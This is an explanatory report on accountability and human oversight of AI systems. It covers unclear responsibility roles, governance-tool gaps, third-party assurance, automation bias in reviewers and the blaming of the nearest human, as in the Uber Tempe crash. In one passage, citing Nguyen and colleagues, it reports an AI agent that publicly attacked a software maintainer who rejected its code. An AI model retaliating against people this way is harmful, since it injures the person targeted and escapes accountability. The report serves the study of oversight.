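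Ten of the 15 people interviewed wanted clearer lines of responsibility. People in some departments saw AI compliance as paperwork that distracted them from their main job, and thought another department should do it. Those in marketing and business development tended to think it was the job of the supplier or the compliance team. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, so these counts are only a rough guide.

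Poor training can make a completed check worthless. Among the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, one found practitioners trying to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although other features can reveal it. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Amsterdam's model looked biased against different groups depending on the measure, so a compliance officer who sees only the selected results could easily approve an unfair system.

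People who have the relevant information often lack the authority to act on it. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts offer leaders several sets of features for a model, and the leaders choose mainly by profit. The analyst can see the bias but cannot act on it, and nobody asks the leader to justify the choice to the people it affects. This arrangement would still look sound in a RACI table, which would list the analyst as responsible and the leader as accountable.

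### What gets lost between roles

Handovers cause problems even when each person does their own job well. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists struggle to explain the results of fairness tests to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to translate policy into instructions that engineers can use. In one company, the results were hard to explain because there were no notes on how the team had built the model's inputs and chosen its measures. Similar problems arise between companies. A supplier that wants to test for bias may need personal data that only its customer holds, and the customer may know little about the design of the supplier's model.

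*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 conditions under which nobody can be held accountable. The list draws on 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 experts, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds and seven were lawyers. Some of the conditions develop over time, as developers hand a system over, the data change and updates accumulate. One expert asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has been learning from new data for six months. In other cases a person is responsible on paper but has no power to intervene. The interviews also revealed that many people who build AI do not know the professional standards exist, a simpler problem that the papers had missed.

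Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible. Their best example is an AI agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a widely used programming library after the maintainer rejected its code. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent, so there was no one to question. Most of the 20 conditions seem easier to fix. A company can give a named person the power to intervene, keep old versions of a model and tell its staff about a standard. But the researchers do explain why a better log alone would not help if the person named in it has no authority.

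Data work has long had low status and poor handovers. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners working on high-stakes AI in fields such as health, farming and credit in India, the United States and several African countries. They used the term "data cascade" for harm that builds up from an early problem with data, and 92 per cent of the practitioners had experienced at least one. Teams often discovered the problem late, sometimes only after the system was in use. Practitioners got more recognition for building models than for preparing data, so they had little reason to look for such problems earlier.

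The delivery driver's refusal was a small data cascade, which began when a data wrangler merged two tables. A RACI table would have named him, but not given him time to check the units or credit for doing so. Deng and colleagues find some improvement in the treatment of data annotators, the often outsourced workers who label examples for a model to learn from. Several companies have tried better pay and closer contact with engineers, but annotators still have few ways to object to labelling instructions they think are biased.

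### Product managers who delegate to AI

Product managers now hand some of their work to AI. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 731 also shared records of how they used the company's AI tools. Among product managers who did not manage other staff, 73 per cent used generative AI to draft or refine documents and 52 per cent used it to summarise them.

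Managers readily delegated tasks such as formatting and meeting notes to AI, but were more reluctant to delegate work for which they felt highly accountable, such as product specifications. One manager said of a newsletter that the AI was "now responsible but I am still accountable", which is the distinction between "responsible" (R) and "accountable" (A) in a RACI table.

Practice did not always match this principle. Another manager used AI to turn brainstorming notes into product requirements. The fictional recruiting company would have used this kind of document to state that a person must confirm every rejection. If an AI draft left that requirement out, a hurried manager might not notice. Although 67 per cent knew about problems such as bias in these tools, only 49 per cent regularly acted to reduce them.

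The respondents may well be keener on AI than other product managers, because Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, and only 17 per cent of those invited answered the survey. The study also measured how accountable respondents felt but did not examine whether anyone made them explain a mistake.

### Governance tools that neglect the beginning and the end

Practitioners can choose from a great many checklists, software packages and document templates. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, classified 226 of these tools by the roles and stages they address. The creators of only 82 had offered any evidence that their tool was usable or effective, and the researchers set a low bar, since a hypothetical case study was enough. The 82 cover the stages of a project unevenly:

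| Stage | Share of the 82 tools that address it |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the system is worth building | 17% |
| Turning the aim into a technical problem | 33% |
| Collecting data | 50% |
| Processing data | 54% |
| Modelling | 60% |
| Testing | 48% |
| Validation | 51% |
| Deployment | 23% |
| Monitoring | 27% |

The imbalance between roles is even greater. Developers, including data scientists and data engineers, appear in 78 per cent of the tools. Designers, including product managers, domain experts and compliance staff, appear in 54 per cent. Only 18 per cent address leaders, 11 per cent the people who use a system's output and 10 per cent the people it affects. Only one tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected people a say in whether a system is worth building, the question Amsterdam's welfare recipients most wanted to answer.

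Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that leaders therefore adopt AI without fully understanding its benefits and risks. Their figures do not establish this, because the study excluded high-level guidance, the kind that organisations such as the ICO usually write for executives. That exclusion is less likely to explain the gap for front-line users, who need practical help with particular decisions.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents a method designed to cover every role and stage. An outside assessor finds the person who holds each role, interviews them about the stages they worked on, and collects the data, code and documents. The assessor then grades both the process and the results at each stage on a four-point scale and recommends improvements. The assessor can also give an overall verdict of not having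 had enough access to judge. An Ombudsman with that option might have used it in the Robodebt case.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. Leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to be seen using AI, and nobody had properly consulted the employees who were meant to use the tool. One interviewee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". An assessment at the start might have saved the firm the whole cost.

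The other was a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Three successive teams had worked on it, and a front-line user could not find out how it would affect people who needed housing. Three of the seven people interviewed were each a designer, developer and deployer, so at least some of the staff who built the tool were also responsible for checking it. Someone reading a form with a separate box for each role would notice this overlap only by comparing the names.

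These trials are encouraging but test only part of the method. The researchers conducted the interviews themselves and did not collect data on either system's performance, so they could not check what people told them. They also did not interview anyone in need of housing. One of the six outside experts they consulted could not "fathom" any organisation the expert had worked with submitting to such an assessment. The accounting firm PwC sponsored the university centre that funded the work, and firms like PwC stand to gain if assurance becomes common.

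### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Many schemes rely on an implementer to catch what everyone else missed. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, makes this difficult. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system raised no warning, or follow its bad advice despite evidence against it.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. The suggestions were wrong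 far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and people may be less watchful when errors are rare.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. When the AI was more accurate than the people working with it, they often overruled it when it was right.

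Suppose a credit model gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If loan officers correct half of those errors but wrongly override 4 per cent of the 950 sound decisions, they remove 25 errors and add 38, so the bank ends up with 63 wrong decisions instead of 50. The bank may still want people involved because applicants need someone who can listen to them, but it should not assume that a human check improves accuracy.

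Reviewers' working conditions often make errors more likely. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave domain experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline marks or the system's likely weaknesses.

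In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, but a deployer could meet all three conditions and still give overseers only 15 seconds per case.

### Who gets the blame

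Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people blame a human more for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI system than when it is another person. In four online experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member lending team that had made an error. The team consisted of an employee and either an AI system or another employee, and the story did not indicate which of them was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

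| Error | Employee | Score beside an AI system | Score beside a colleague | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances | Someone else | About 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans too large to repay | Participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending, repeated | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
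| Discriminatory lending, repeated | Participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so most of these effects are medium. If d is 0.5 and we randomly pick one person who read about the AI team and one who read about the human team, the first would give the employee a higher score about 64 per cent of the time.

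In the experiment on falsified finances and file numbers, participants thought the AI system had less freedom to act than a human colleague, and this belief statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. The belief is reasonable, so the results do not prove that participants were irrational. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the cases were imaginary. The scale also offered only two candidates for blame, so participants could not assign any to the bank that set up the team or the company that supplied the AI, although a real investigator could and should.

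When investigators or courts also overlook the organisation, the employee becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The board gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of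 measures to keep them attentive. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car and had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down.

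### What helps reviewers

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors in a simulated task. This suggests that a bank should question its loan officers about whether their decisions were right, not only about how fast they worked or how often they overrode the system.

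Making people think before they accept the machine's answer may also help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the AI's answer with an explanation did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a manager who chooses software by asking staff what they like could reject the safest option.

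The evidence for explanations alone is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear sign that adding them improved the combined performance of people and AI. In a hospital study, sepsis deaths fell after nurses began screening alerts. This is promising evidence for a dedicated reviewer, though the study could not isolate the effect of the nurses' judgement.

Other proposals are sensible but remain recommendations. Faas and colleagues draw 12 design considerations from their workshops and from psychological research on good jobs, to give reviewers a clear role, insight into the AI, meaningful work and contact with colleagues. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. One person would correct individual outputs as they appear, developers would look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers would enforce the rules. The loan officer would then no longer have the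 impossible job of spotting a bias that shows up only across many cases.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and an employer can measure part of that directly. A bank could mix old applications with known errors into its loan officers' ordinary work and count how many errors they catch and how many sound decisions they overturn. It could then repeat the test after giving them more time or a different screen.
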